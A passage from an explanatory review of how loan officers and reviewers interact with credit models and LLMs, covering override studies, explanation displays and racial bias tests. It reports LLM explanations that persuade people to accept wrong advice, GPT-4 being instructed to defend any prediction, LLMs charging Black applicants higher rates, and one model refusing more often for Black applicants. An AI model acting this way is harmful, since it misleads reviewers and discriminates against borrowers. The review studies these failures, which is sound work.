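Chen and colleagues' December 2025 draft reported that the officers reduced the lender's profit by an average of 223 yuan per loan, but the April 2026 version reported that they increased it by 1,044 yuan. The loans and the officers' actual profit were the same in both versions, but the estimated profit under the model's terms fell from 13,377 yuan per loan to 12,109.

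The change came from the interest rate that Chen and colleagues applied to loans the model would have denied. In December they used the rate in the model's report, which was often so high that they doubted borrowers would have accepted it. In April they used the average rate on the loans approved in the previous month, reasoning that the lender would have lent the money to someone else.

The April assumption is more realistic about the rate, since a lender that follows a recommendation to deny a loan can't collect the interest in the report. But the average result for a sample of 18,490 loans shouldn't depend so heavily on a rate that nobody paid. It does because the model recommended denying three fifths of the loans.

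### Defaults and missing rejections

Chen and colleagues also assume that each borrower would have had the same outcome, repayment or default, on either set of terms. Miao Liu, who also wrote the earlier study of Chinese loan officers, discussed their paper at a conference in May 2026 and called this assumption the most troubling. Suppose the bakery's owner could manage a debt of 100,000 yuan but not 200,000. The officer's larger loan would then have caused the default, but under the assumption she would have defaulted on the smaller loan too. The calculation would therefore understate the cost of the officer's mistake.

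The assumption is hardest to defend for applicants the model would have refused. If such a borrower defaulted, the model was right, but the calculation still counts part of the loss against the model's terms. The assumption is also inconsistent with how the April version treats interest. If the lender would have lent the money to other people, the calculation should include their risk of default as well as their interest rate.

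About 16% of the loans fell at least ten days behind, which is how the company defines default. With the five-to-one costs from an earlier example, overriding denials pays only if more than 83% of the borrowers approved this way repay. Overall, 84% of the loans avoided default, but this includes loans the model had approved, which were probably safer. However, a borrower who is ten days late may still repay in full, so the losses could be much smaller than the 16% default rate implies.

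The data also leave out every application that the officers rejected. An officer who turned down someone the model had approved may have prevented a bad loan or wrongly rejected a good one, and neither would affect the average. Liu suggested at least counting these cases. If they are under 5% of applications, the concern is small, but if they are 20% to 30%, the findings about what makes officers better or worse need stronger caveats.

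It is therefore uncertain whether the officers made the lender any money overall. Comparisons between two overrides are somewhat more reliable, because errors in the estimate matter less if they affect both in the same way.

### What distinguished better overrides from worse ones

Chen and colleagues examined which conditions made the officers contribute more or less. The table shows the effect of each condition in percentage points of the amount borrowed, so +0.46 means 460 yuan more profit on a loan of 100,000 yuan. An asterisk marks an effect that could easily be due to chance.

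| Condition | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26* | +0.48 |
| Comment covers business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02* | +0.47 |
| Comment covers family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20* | +0.79 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15* |
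| Officer and borrower share a home province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31* |
| Customer officer works in a remote region | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20* |
| Officer is behind colleagues on approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval came at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00* | −0.60 |
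| Approval came around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22* | −0.85 |

A statistical model with all twelve conditions, plus the month, industry and officer, accounted for only 3% of the variation, so a lender couldn't use these conditions to predict which individual overrides would improve a loan.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only loans that hadn't defaulted, and most of the effects barely changed. With all twelve conditions in the analysis, the effect of sharing a home province was -1.17 points in the full sample and -1.09 among loans without a default, and the effect of family support was 0.36 and 0.33, respectively. They take this as reassurance that the assumption about defaults isn't driving the results. But when a borrower repays, profit under the officer's terms can differ from profit under the model's only through the loan size and the interest rate. So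 the effects mostly describe how much officers lent and what they charged, and are weak evidence that officers picked out the borrowers who would repay.

### Soft information

The officers' comments include facts that a model would struggle to find. One officer wrote that "the client has a legal case pending, but he is the plaintiff." The model's data might show only that there was a lawsuit. Another officer explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation, which was now finished, and a third said that the borrower's son was willing to help with the interest.

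An officer's comment in the December draft describes a case similar to the bakery's. The officer had learned that the borrower paid his suppliers with credit from a large company, and that the online credit report didn't reflect the details. A half-hour conversation can reveal an obligation like the oven loan.

Overrides were 0.2 to 0.5 points more profitable when the comments contained this sort of information. In the December draft, the benefit was larger when officers had overridden a recommendation to deny than when they had followed a recommendation to approve. This makes sense because an officer needs a reason to lend to someone the model rates as too risky, usually one from outside the model's data.

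However, officers also use the comments to justify their decisions. An officer who has already decided to double a limit may write more, and look harder for favourable facts, than one who accepts the model's limit. Larger loans raise measured profit when borrowers repay, so long comments would go with higher profit even if the information in them were useless. Liu raised a related concern, that officers approve applicants selectively when they think they have an advantage in soft information. The data include favourable comments about approved applicants but omit any about rejected ones.

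One of Chen and colleagues' checks supports this doubt. They recalculated profit assuming that borrowers would draw the same amount under either limit, unless the model's limit was too low. Only two of the five measures of soft information still had a detectable effect, and both effects were below 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption unreasonable because people tend to borrow more when their limit is higher. That is probably true on average, but the borrower in their worked example could have drawn the full amount under either limit.

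### Hometown ties and pressure to approve

Officers contributed about one percentage point less when they came from the same province as the borrower. Chen and colleagues see this as favouritism, since shared origins are a common basis for personal networks in China. A province is a broad measure of shared origin, so most of these officers and borrowers were probably strangers. If the effect is real, it could be larger for officers who know the borrower.

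Excluding defaulted loans hardly changed the effect, so officers were probably giving these borrowers cheaper loans or raising their limits by less. Cheaper loans fit the favouritism explanation better. They earn the lender less even if the borrower makes every payment on time, so a lender that looks for favouritism only in its default figures could miss it.

Officers also did worse when they had approved fewer loans so far that day than was typical at the same point in the previous week. The number of approvals affected their bonuses, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. An officer who is behind may rush the interview or agree to a low rate to finish the file. But difficult applications that day might also explain both the slow pace and the lower profit.

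Overrides were also less profitable in remote regions. Loan officers are supposed to assess the customer officers who bring in applications, but they visit those in remote areas less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that this weaker oversight explains the difference in profitability, but businesses in remote regions may also differ in ways unrelated to oversight.

All three effects remained, at between 0.4 and 0.9 points, when borrowers drew the same amount under either limit. They are the study's most robust findings, and they concern the officers' incentives rather than their ability to judge a business.

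### Fatigue and requests for documents

The officers contributed 0.23 points less in the two busiest hours (10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m.) and 0.39 points less around public holidays. Chen and colleagues attribute both results to mental fatigue. Officers start at 8 a.m., so a heavy workload seems a better explanation than fatigue for the morning drop.

The timing of a decision isn't enough to distinguish one cause from another. In the December draft, approvals in the last working hour on Fridays were also less profitable. Chen and colleagues attributed this to officers rushing to meet weekly targets, but fatigue would explain it equally well. The evidence for fatigue is also fragile, because both effects disappeared when borrowers drew the same amount under either limit.

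Chen and colleagues count two other conditions as algorithm aversion. One is that the officer asked for documents the model had already processed, such as bank statements or a business licence. The officer might have distrusted the model, but might also have been checking something, which is part of a reviewer's job. For example, the bakery's bank statements could reveal the oven loan.

The data don't show that these document requests do harm. Considered alone, they were associated with profit 0.48 points lower, but once the analysis included the other conditions, the difference was 0.20 points and could easily be due to chance. Officers made fewer requests when someone had referred the borrower or when the officers' comments contained soft information. They may have asked for documents when they had little other information, and that lack of information, rather than the request, would then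 explain the lower profit.

The second supposed sign of aversion, that the borrower had loans from other lenders, is a fact about the borrower and doesn't show the officer's attitude to the model. It had the largest effect in the study, at −1.47 points. Chen and colleagues reason that a model has an advantage with complicated debts, so an officer who departs from its recommendation in such cases is rejecting a better assessment. In the December draft, they used the same fact to measure the application's complexity. Complexity is the simpler explanation, and it matches Jansen and colleagues' finding that human underwriters fell behind on complex loans. This suggests taking particular care before overriding a model on a borrower with several debts, provided that the model has data on all of them.

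### A change in how the lender judged its officers

On July 1, 2024, the lender began to give equal weight in officers' evaluations to the number of loans they approved and the default rate of the loans approved over the previous 12 months. Loan quality had been a less explicit part of evaluations until then. Now an officer who approved weak loans to raise the count would get a worse evaluation later if those loans defaulted.

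The harm from a shared home province fell from 1.57 points in the first half of the year to 0.31 in the second, and the harm from remote customer officers fell from 0.88 to 0.20. Neither drop is likely to be due to chance. The benefit of comments about family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points. This suggests officers favoured fewer people and made better use of what they learned once bad loans counted against them. Jung's experiment in Egypt gives some support for the decline in favouritism, since doubling performance pay closed the gap in approvals between male and female names.

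Other problems got worse. The harm from being behind colleagues rose from 0.60 to 0.94 points, perhaps because approval numbers still made up half of each officer's evaluation. The effect of peak hours rose from nothing to 0.60 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who have to think harder about quality tire more quickly, or at least have more to lose when they are busy. If so, a lender that makes officers responsible for defaults should also give them fewer files.

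The comparison is only between two halves of one year, with no group of officers who stayed under the old rules. The officers had also gained six months' experience with the model. Chen and colleagues had to drop 6,791 loans that hadn't yet matured. These were probably concentrated in the second half, which has 7,115 loans in the final sample compared with 11,375 in the first, so the later loans may lean towards borrowers who took short loans or repaid early. The new evaluation is a reasonable explanation for the changes, but to be confident, a lender would need to introduce it for some officers and not others.

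### A slider for adjusting a model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) avoids several of these problems with a randomized experiment. It studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later, as a mill might when it sells flour to the bakery. The lenders were 428 suppliers that used the credit-scoring platform Credit2B. Together they had nearly 500,000 customers, too many for staff to study each one closely.

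The platform's predictive credit model is a neural network that classifies customers as likely to pay late or on time. It converts the result into a score from 0 to 100 and recommends how much credit each supplier should allow. Suppliers didn't have to follow the recommendation, but many had internal rules that limited how far their staff could depart from it.

At the end of November 2018, about half the suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider set at the model's recommended credit limit, which staff could move towards "conservative" or "aggressive". An email, a webinar and a banner on the site encouraged them to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other suppliers saw the recommended limit as before, and neither group knew it was in an experiment. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

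The experiment compares suppliers whose staff had more room for judgment, through the slider, with suppliers whose staff had less. Staff in both groups made the final decisions, so it doesn't compare people with a model working alone. Suppliers' departures from the recommended limits increased 18% more in the group with the slider. These suppliers moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. Increases were larger on average than cuts, so staff were using the slider partly to give more credit to customers they thought the model had underrated.

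Over the following months, to February 2019, payment behaviour and credit scores improved more among customers of suppliers with the slider than among customers of the other suppliers. This is better evidence than Chen and colleagues' that people can improve on a model's recommendations, because random assignment made the two groups comparable and no one had to estimate what would have happened on the model's terms. The payment results are more convincing than the later credit scores, which partly reflect a model's output. The experiment was also short, and flour bought on 60 days' credit is a much smaller commitment than a loan for a second shop.

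### Which borrowers benefited

The abstract and introduction of the 2019 working paper can seem to conflict about which customers benefited. According to the abstract, judgment brought no advantage for borrowers "traditionally classified as opaque", meaning those with little public information available to lenders. According to the introduction, the improvements in credit risk came entirely from very opaque private firms.

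The two statements define opaque firms differently. Researchers have traditionally treated small private firms as opaque because they don't publish financial statements. Costello and colleagues divided private firms further, by whether they had social media accounts. Extra judgment helped only for firms without accounts. It made no detectable difference for firms with accounts, probably because the model could draw on newer kinds of public data. If the bakery posts its opening hours on social media, it belongs to the second group.

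The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), makes a milder claim, that the effects were "more pronounced" for borrowers without social media accounts. This is consistent with the working paper about where judgment was most useful, but it doesn't rule out some benefit for other borrowers. The safest conclusion from the two versions is that human judgment adds most where the model has the least information. Whether a borrower has a social media account is only a rough sign of how much information the model has, and probably a poorer one now than in 2018, because models can use far more data.

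The abstract of the published version also reports stronger effects in competitive markets. In the working paper, suppliers with the slider did worse on credit risk where they faced strong competition for a customer, but their sales to those customers grew more. Staff may have knowingly accepted more risk to win orders. This can be a sensible override for a supplier, because the profit on the goods may outweigh a late payment. A bank that lends to the bakery earns only interest and fees, so the same decision would be harder to justify.

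### Private knowledge or a second look

Costello and colleagues propose that staff used private knowledge to correct the model. In *Technology is changing lending*, Sutherland (2021) examines whether the results fit this explanation. If staff were drawing on knowledge from years of dealing with a customer, they should have made the largest changes for long-standing customers. But Sutherland found that the extra departures from the model were concentrated on newer customers. They also appeared larger for public companies than for private ones, although more public information is available about public companies.

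Sutherland considers another explanation, that the slider made the credit limit more noticeable. The limit had previously been a fixed number on a screen, and an email had just told staff to think about it. They may have looked again at customers they would otherwise have left alone, using information that was available to everyone.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every supplier with the slider was also encouraged to use it. A group that was reminded to review its limits but had no slider would have helped. If the reminder alone worked as well as the slider, a lender could gain from making its underwriters reconsider the model's recommendation, even when they have never met the borrower. If it didn't, the lender would do better to spend the money on interviewing borrowers.

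## Explanations and displays that help reviewers catch errors

Costello and colleagues' slider may have worked simply by getting staff to look at a credit limit again. A lender could also show reviewers where to look, usually by displaying an explanation with the recommendation, such as the factors that counted most for and against the applicant. Field experiments with a predictive model suggest that this can help loan officers correct the model's mistakes. But in a laboratory test where an LLM generated the explanations, people accepted wrong advice more often.

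### When an explanation is worth reading

An explanation helps a reviewer find errors only if wrong recommendations tend to come with worse explanations than right ones. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 files, and a reviewer finds the explanation convincing for 95% of the right recommendations but only 40% of the wrong ones. That leaves 105 unconvincing explanations, 45 for right recommendations and 60 for wrong ones. Overriding all 105 would remove 60 errors and add 45, raising accuracy from 90% to 91.5%.

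Now suppose a fluent LLM writes the explanations, and the reviewer finds 95% of them convincing whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Of 1,000 explanations, 50 are unconvincing, and 5 of those accompany wrong recommendations. That 10% matches the model's error rate on all files, so reading the explanations doesn't help the reviewer identify errors. If the reviewer also trusts recommendations more when they come with reasons, the explanations do harm.

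An LLM's instructions can push it to defend a prediction whether or not it is right. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to support whatever the model had predicted, and told it that the study was "aimed at enhancing human trust in AI system advice". A list of factors taken straight from a predictive credit model, like the SHAP scores that experts rated in Sachan and colleagues' study, is less polished, and a reviewer can see when the factors don't fit together.

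### Showing or hiding the model's reasons

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2026), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the gain varied across the four combinations.

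Lu discusses the results in the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible, and the gain came from the fairly few cases in which people corrected its mistakes. Disclosing the rationale made evaluators' overrides more selective and more likely to be right, but not much more frequent.

A better choice of files to override can improve accuracy considerably, even if the number of overrides stays the same. The hypothetical reviewer described earlier overrode 75 of 1,000 files and was right on 30, which lowered accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. If 50 of those 75 overrides had been right, accuracy would have risen to 92.5%.

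The cue that improved selection was what Wang and colleagues call algorithm self-contradiction. According to Lu, evaluators were significantly more likely to disagree with the algorithm when the factors it highlighted seemed inconsistent with each other, and those disagreements were much more likely to improve the decision. Suppose a model recommends refusing the bakery and lists steady sales, a clean payment record and a fall in its bank balance as the main factors. The first two are reasons to lend, so the reviewer can look into the third, and might find in the bank statements that the owner had just paid cash for a new mixer.

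Contradictions probably point to errors because they tend to appear when the evidence is mixed and the model's decision is close. They also give the reviewer a reason from the file to override the decision. Wang and colleagues found that differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not contribute to the gain from working together. An officer who simply weighs the facts differently from the model will therefore override it more often, but not necessarily when it is wrong. In Liu's study, for example, Chinese loan officers cut loans by too much when the accounts contained alarming figures.

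The four scenarios in the paper differ in how much information they provide and whether they disclose the AI's rationale. The introduction to the interview says officers decided better when they "were encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations, but when the interviewer asks how the researchers encouraged disagreement, Lu answers that they varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's explanatory signals. The experiment is therefore evidence for showing reviewers the model's reasons, but not that a lender can get the same result by telling them to be sceptical.

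### Why too much disagreement does harm

Wang and colleagues found that disagreement had a large but nonlinear effect on decision quality. Lu adds that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

If a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 files, a reviewer who overrides 250 and catches every error also turns 150 right recommendations into wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. When both kinds of mistake count equally, overriding more than 200 of these files always lowers accuracy. More generally, the share of files overridden has to stay below twice the model's error rate to improve accuracy, and the limit is lower for reviewers who miss some errors. Telling reviewers to challenge an accurate model more often could easily push them past this limit.

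Lu reports that in the experiment, collaboration reduced wrong rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals. This is encouraging for applicants, but bad approvals may still have increased, and even a small increase matters if each one costs much more than a wrong rejection. If it costs five times as much, four extra bad approvals cancel the benefit of 20 fewer wrong rejections. The finding also depends on how well the researchers could tell which refused applicants would have repaid, since a lender doesn't normally find out.

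### More information and an explanation together

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information loan officers had, whether the officers worked with a machine-learning model, and whether they could see the model's explanation.

The smaller version of the files described in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) contained 12 items common in lending, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. The larger version added about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online games, and location data showing visits to places such as malls and hospitals. These are mostly facts about a person, whereas a small business loan would also involve the firm's accounts.

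| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, before the company used AI | Ordinary practice | 12.8% |
| Officers alone | Large file | 10.6% |
| Model alone | Large file | 5.2% |
| Officers with the model and its explanation | Large file | 3.1% |

With the large file and an explanation, officers and the model together had a default rate 7.5 percentage points lower than officers alone (the article gives 7.3) and about two points lower than the model alone. Lu and Zhang found that officers who had only the large file or only the explanation did not improve on the model's results.

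Lu and Zhang interpret this using a theory that distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, analytical thinking. In their view, a large file makes the task hard enough for officers to think carefully, and the explanation gives them an example of how to reason about it. They also found that officers connected newly prominent features with overlooked ones and could correct the model's mistakes. For instance, an explanation might show that a model marked an applicant down for a drop in spending. An officer who also sees several hospital visits could reasonably guess that the applicant had been ill and the drop was temporary.

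If this is right, reviewers need other information to compare with an explanation. A reviewer who has only 12 facts can read why the model decided as it did but has little basis for contradicting it. The officers also didn't need the kind of private knowledge about the borrower that Costello and colleagues supposed their suppliers' staff had in order to improve on the model.

To judge how much the officers contributed, a lender would have to compare approval rates as well as default rates, because the default rate covers only loans that the company made. Suppose the model approves 1,000 applicants, 52 of whom would default. An officer who turns down 22 of those defaulters and nobody else lowers the default rate to 3.1%. So does an officer who turns down 300 applicants, 30 of whom would have defaulted. If a default costs the lender five times as much as refusing a good borrower, the first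 officer saves the lender 110 units, while the second saves 150 by avoiding defaults but loses 270 by refusing good borrowers.

The two experiments may overlap. Lu and Zhang worked on both, each experiment varied the amount of information and how visible the model's reasons were, and the papers acknowledge the same research grant. Wang and colleagues cite the microloan paper, and Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, lists the two as separate papers, but separate papers can use the same data. Counting them as one body of evidence is safer than treating them as two independent confirmations.

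Their main results also differ somewhat. Wang and colleagues report that people and the algorithm together outperformed either alone, while Lu and Zhang found an advantage over the model only when officers had both rich information and an explanation. The difference could come from the measures used. *1 + 1 > 2?* compares default rates, while Lu, in describing the other experiment, emphasizes wrong rejections, which don't appear in a default rate.

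### An assistant that answers questions about the model

A credit model's list of factors can be hard to read, and an LLM could explain it in conversation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025; XAI stands for explainable AI) tested this with 306 online participants, of whom 22.5% had some background in machine learning. The participants were not underwriters, and no real loans were involved. Each participant judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts about each, such as income, loan amount and credit history. They first decided unaided, then saw a predictive model's recommendation and could change their answer.

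He et al. compared five groups of participants. The first saw only the recommendation. The second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the most important factors and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. The third got the same explanations through a scripted chat with buttons. The fourth used a version of that chat that reminded participants of the three factors they had used in their own first decision. For the fifth, GPT-4 ran the chat, chose the explanations and put them into words. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up comparison outside their registered plan, so its results are more exploratory.

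The paper reports participants' accuracy and how often they agreed with the model. Because the model was right 70% of the time, these two figures are enough to calculate overreliance and underreliance. The calculation uses the method applied earlier to Jung's officers, with agreement (0.7c + 0.3w) as a second equation, where c and w are the shares of right and wrong recommendations that people followed. In the GPT-4 group, agreement was 89% and accuracy was 63%, so people followed about 87% of the right recommendations and 93% of the wrong ones.

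| What participants saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 70% | 24% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| With a dashboard | 85% | 14% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| With a scripted chat | 87% | 10% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| With a scripted chat about their own reasons | 85% | 15% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| With a GPT-4 chat | 93% | 13% | 63% | 62 minutes |

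Every kind of explanation made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. In the GPT-4 group, the gain from accepting more right recommendations almost exactly offset the loss from accepting more wrong ones. No difference in accuracy between the groups was statistically significant, although the GPT-4 sessions took nearly three times as long as those with only a recommendation.

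The clearest evidence of harm comes from files where the participant's first answer was right and the model was wrong. People who saw only the recommendation kept their right answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those who had the dashboard and 11% for those who had GPT-4. The GPT-4 rate was statistically significantly lower than each of the other two. Since these participants had already reached the right answer, the advice and its explanations must have led them to change it.

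By a rough estimate from these figures, a little under half of people's first, unaided answers were wrong on files where the model was wrong. After they saw the recommendation, 70% of their final answers on those files were wrong, rising to 93% when GPT-4 explained it. This comparison, which Jung's published results lack, points to strong automation bias, at least among people who don't lend for a living.

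Participants with the GPT-4 chat also understood the model less well than those with the other kinds of explanation. The three factors they each considered most important matched the model's own ranking significantly less well. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

Experienced loan officers may be harder to persuade. In Jung's experiment in Egypt, officers who could question a chatbot followed wrong approvals about as often as officers who could only read its reasons. But those who could question it rarely did, whereas He and colleagues required participants to view at least two kinds of explanation for every applicant. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might explain a credit model more faithfully but also more persuasively.

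### Showing fewer reasons

More explanation isn't necessarily better. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4's analysis made no significant difference, whether participants saw it all at once or one feature at a time. In the one-at-a-time version, participants had to mark whether they agreed with each piece of analysis, but the software picked the pieces at random.

The researchers then built a system that chooses which pieces of analysis to show. It learns from past participants how each piece changes people's decisions. For a new case, it estimates the effect of showing each remaining piece, picks the one with the best expected result, and stops when another piece is unlikely to help. In a second randomised experiment, people who saw the selected analysis were significantly more accurate and relied less on wrong recommendations than people who were given the other display methods.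 They were also shown fewer pieces.

This is the best result here for LLM-written text, but the tasks were predictions such as a person's income, not loan decisions. To train such a system, a lender would have to collect data on how its own reviewers react, and repeat the work when it changed the model or the memo.

A more basic difficulty is that the software has to estimate how likely the recommendation is to be right. If the estimate is low, it can show analysis that raises doubts. For the bakery, the coverage ratio of 1.30 would lead to a high estimate, so the software would show the text most likely to persuade the reviewer to agree with the approval. Selective display can therefore help with files on which the model has low confidence, but it could make a mistake harder to catch when confidence is high.

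### What a lender could put on the screen

The table compares four designs by their evidence and their cost in time.

| Design | Evidence | Time cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer judges the file before seeing the advice | All of He and colleagues' participants did this, and overreliance was still at least 70% | High if it means a full review of every file |
| Each figure in the memo links to its source | Three financial analysts were more accurate when they could open the documents and question the tool than when they accepted its first answer | 1.2 minutes per question, compared with 0.3 |
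| The screen shows contradictions | Wang and colleagues' field experiment, with a predictive model | Depends on how many files have one |
| Software selects which reasons to show | Li and colleagues' second experiment, outside lending | Less reading per file, but a large effort to set up |

Because every participant judged the file first, He and colleagues can't show whether doing so reduces overreliance, only that it isn't a sufficient safeguard. They cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing functions", or steps that make people think before they accept advice, reduced overreliance.

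The reviewer could do one part of the analysis before opening the memo, which would take less time than judging the whole file first. For the bakery, the reviewer could list every debt in the documents, which would require reading the notes, where the oven loan appears. The list would give payments of $180,000 a year, so the memo's figure of $150,000 would stand out. This approach would need testing, because reviewers who know the memo contains a list may make their own carelessly.

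Links work best for catching figures that the LLM has misread. They should highlight the column heading as well as the number, because Nandula's small models often took a value from the wrong column. Links can't reveal a debt that the memo leaves out, because there is no figure to link from. A lender could catch some of these omissions by also listing the pages that the memo never cites. In the bakery's case, that list would include the page that discloses the oven loan.

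Showing reviewers the factors that contradict a recommendation has the strongest support, since the evidence comes from a field experiment in lending, but an LLM could easily remove those contradictions. If a lender asks it to turn a credit model's factors into a smooth argument for refusal, it may leave out the steady sales and clean payment record that are the reviewer's best clue that the refusal is wrong. A lender should give the LLM the credit model's ranking of factors, which the LLMs in Geng and colleagues' test were poor at guessing, and show the original list next to the LLM's text so that the reviewer can compare them.

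When the LLM makes the recommendation itself, there is no such list, and its explanation may be consistent but wrong. The reviewer can learn more from contradictions between documents. Ordinary software could compare the regular payments in the bakery's bank statements with the debts in the memo and flag a $2,500 monthly payment with no corresponding loan. The reviewer would still have to find out what the payment was for, because the software would also flag $2,500 a month in oven rent.

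## Whether human review corrects discrimination

An underwriter who reviews one file at a time can check a business's debts against its bank statements, but can't tell whether the model would have treated the owner differently under another name. Finding out requires running the same application twice and changing only the name.

Some LLMs have treated otherwise identical borrowers differently by race, and the available evidence gives little reason to expect human reviewers to correct this. The evidence comes mainly from two studies that each address part of the question. One tested LLMs on mortgage applications without reviewers, and the other tested bankers who reviewed a predictive model's advice in a lending game.

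### The same mortgage application with a different race

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. The public data lacked credit scores, so the researchers assigned scores of 640, 715 and 790. They sent the model six versions of each application, using each score once with the applicant's race given as Black and once as white. The model had to approve or refuse the loan and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%, in half-point steps. No underwriter saw its answers, which were not used to decide any real loans.

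The paper's August 2025 version reports that GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants and chose interest rates 0.35 points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have the same effect on approval, and lowering it by about 30 points would have the same effect on the rate. The gaps were wider for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 points for approval and 0.47 points for the rate. That rate gap would add about $35,700 of interest over 30 years to an average loan of $334,000.

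Bowen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 Turbo might have been using race as a clue to risk that the other figures missed, using 1,000 approved loans with known credit scores and repayment records. They found no significant difference in how often Black and white borrowers fell behind, and the lenders' own rates showed little racial gap after accounting for credit risk. GPT-4 Turbo's rates also showed little gap when the prompt left race out. When the prompt included the borrower's actual race, the model gave Black borrowers higher rates than their credit risk explained, with no visible basis in these borrowers' repayment records.

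### Other models and indirect clues

Bowen and colleagues ran the same test on eight LLMs from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI available in April 2024. All eight assigned higher interest rates to Black applicants. Approvals varied more across models. The smaller of two Llama 3 models approved everyone, and neither the larger one nor the 2023 version of GPT-4 approved Black applicants significantly less often.

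The more advanced models weren't consistently fairer. Claude 3 Opus had an approval gap of 9.8 points, much larger than the gap for Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model from the same company. Opus also gave a usable answer to only 74% of the prompts that described a Black applicant, but to nearly all that described a white one. In a lender's system, such refusals could delay some applicants' files. All eight models are more than two years old, so these results can't show how large the gaps are in the models a lender would choose today.

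A lender is unlikely to state an applicant's race in the prompt, but the file will usually contain a name and an address. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with names that most people perceive as Black or white, the approval gap was 1.3 points and the rate gap was 0.10 points. When they compared the cities with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state, the rate gap was 0.06 points and approvals did not differ reliably. These gaps are smaller than those found with race labels, but more realistic. A name or a city can also suggest something about wealth, so the model may have been responding to more than race, although the applicant would pay the higher rate either way.

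The study covered only mortgages. The bakery's file would include the owner's name, the shop's address and perhaps a written business plan, so an LLM would have at least as many indirect clues. But the mortgage prompts contained only about a dozen lines of data, and a model given three years of accounts might put less weight on a name. The mortgage gaps are a reason to test an LLM on business loans, but they can't be used to estimate what the lender would find.

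### A changed prompt

When Bowen and colleagues added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question, the approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws was less effective, cutting the approval gap by about 70% and the rate gap by about 30%.

The change is easy to make, but it also lowered the rates for white applicants by 0.11 points, so a lender that adds such a sentence may change its pricing for everyone. The test used only prompts that stated the applicant's race. An LLM that can ignore a line reading "Race: Black" when told to may still be influenced by a name that suggests the applicant's race.

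### What a reviewer would have to change

Suppose a lender used GPT-4 Turbo with the original prompt for 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants who were otherwise identical. At its overall approval rate of about 91%, the model would refuse about 133 of the Black applicants and 48 of the white ones, a difference of 85.

A reviewer who overturned 30% of the refusals in each group would leave about 93 refusals of Black applicants and 34 of white applicants. The difference would fall from 85 to 59, so reviewing both groups alike would leave most of the gap in place. To close it, the reviewer would have to overturn 85 of the 133 refusals of Black applicants and none of the refusals of white applicants. The files don't contain the information needed to identify those 85.

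Discrimination in interest rates is even harder for a reviewer to detect. If the model sets rates in half-point steps, raising the rate by one step for 70% of Black applicants would produce an average gap of 0.35 points. A reviewer who sees a rate of 6.0% on a file has no reason to suspect that the same application would have received 5.5% if it had listed a different race.

### A lending game with 705 bankers

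*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), examined whether professionals correct a biased model. Its participants were 1,411 banking and personnel professionals recruited in Germany and Italy in 2023. The 705 in banking decided whom to lend to, and the others decided whom to hire.

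The researchers used a trust game to simulate lending. They first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants and told them that a banker might lend them 100 points, worth €4.30. The loan would grow to 300 points, and the applicant could return any amount from 0 to 300. On average, applicants chose to return 108 points. Each banker later received the amount that one of their chosen applicants had decided to return.

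The game used real money, but only a few euros. Unlike in an ordinary credit decision, every applicant could afford to repay, so a banker had to guess who would be willing to. The bakery's coverage ratio concerns the owner's ability to repay, which is the part of the decision that underwriters train for.

The AI was a pair of predictive models, not an LLM. Both used an applicant's age, education, income and score on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

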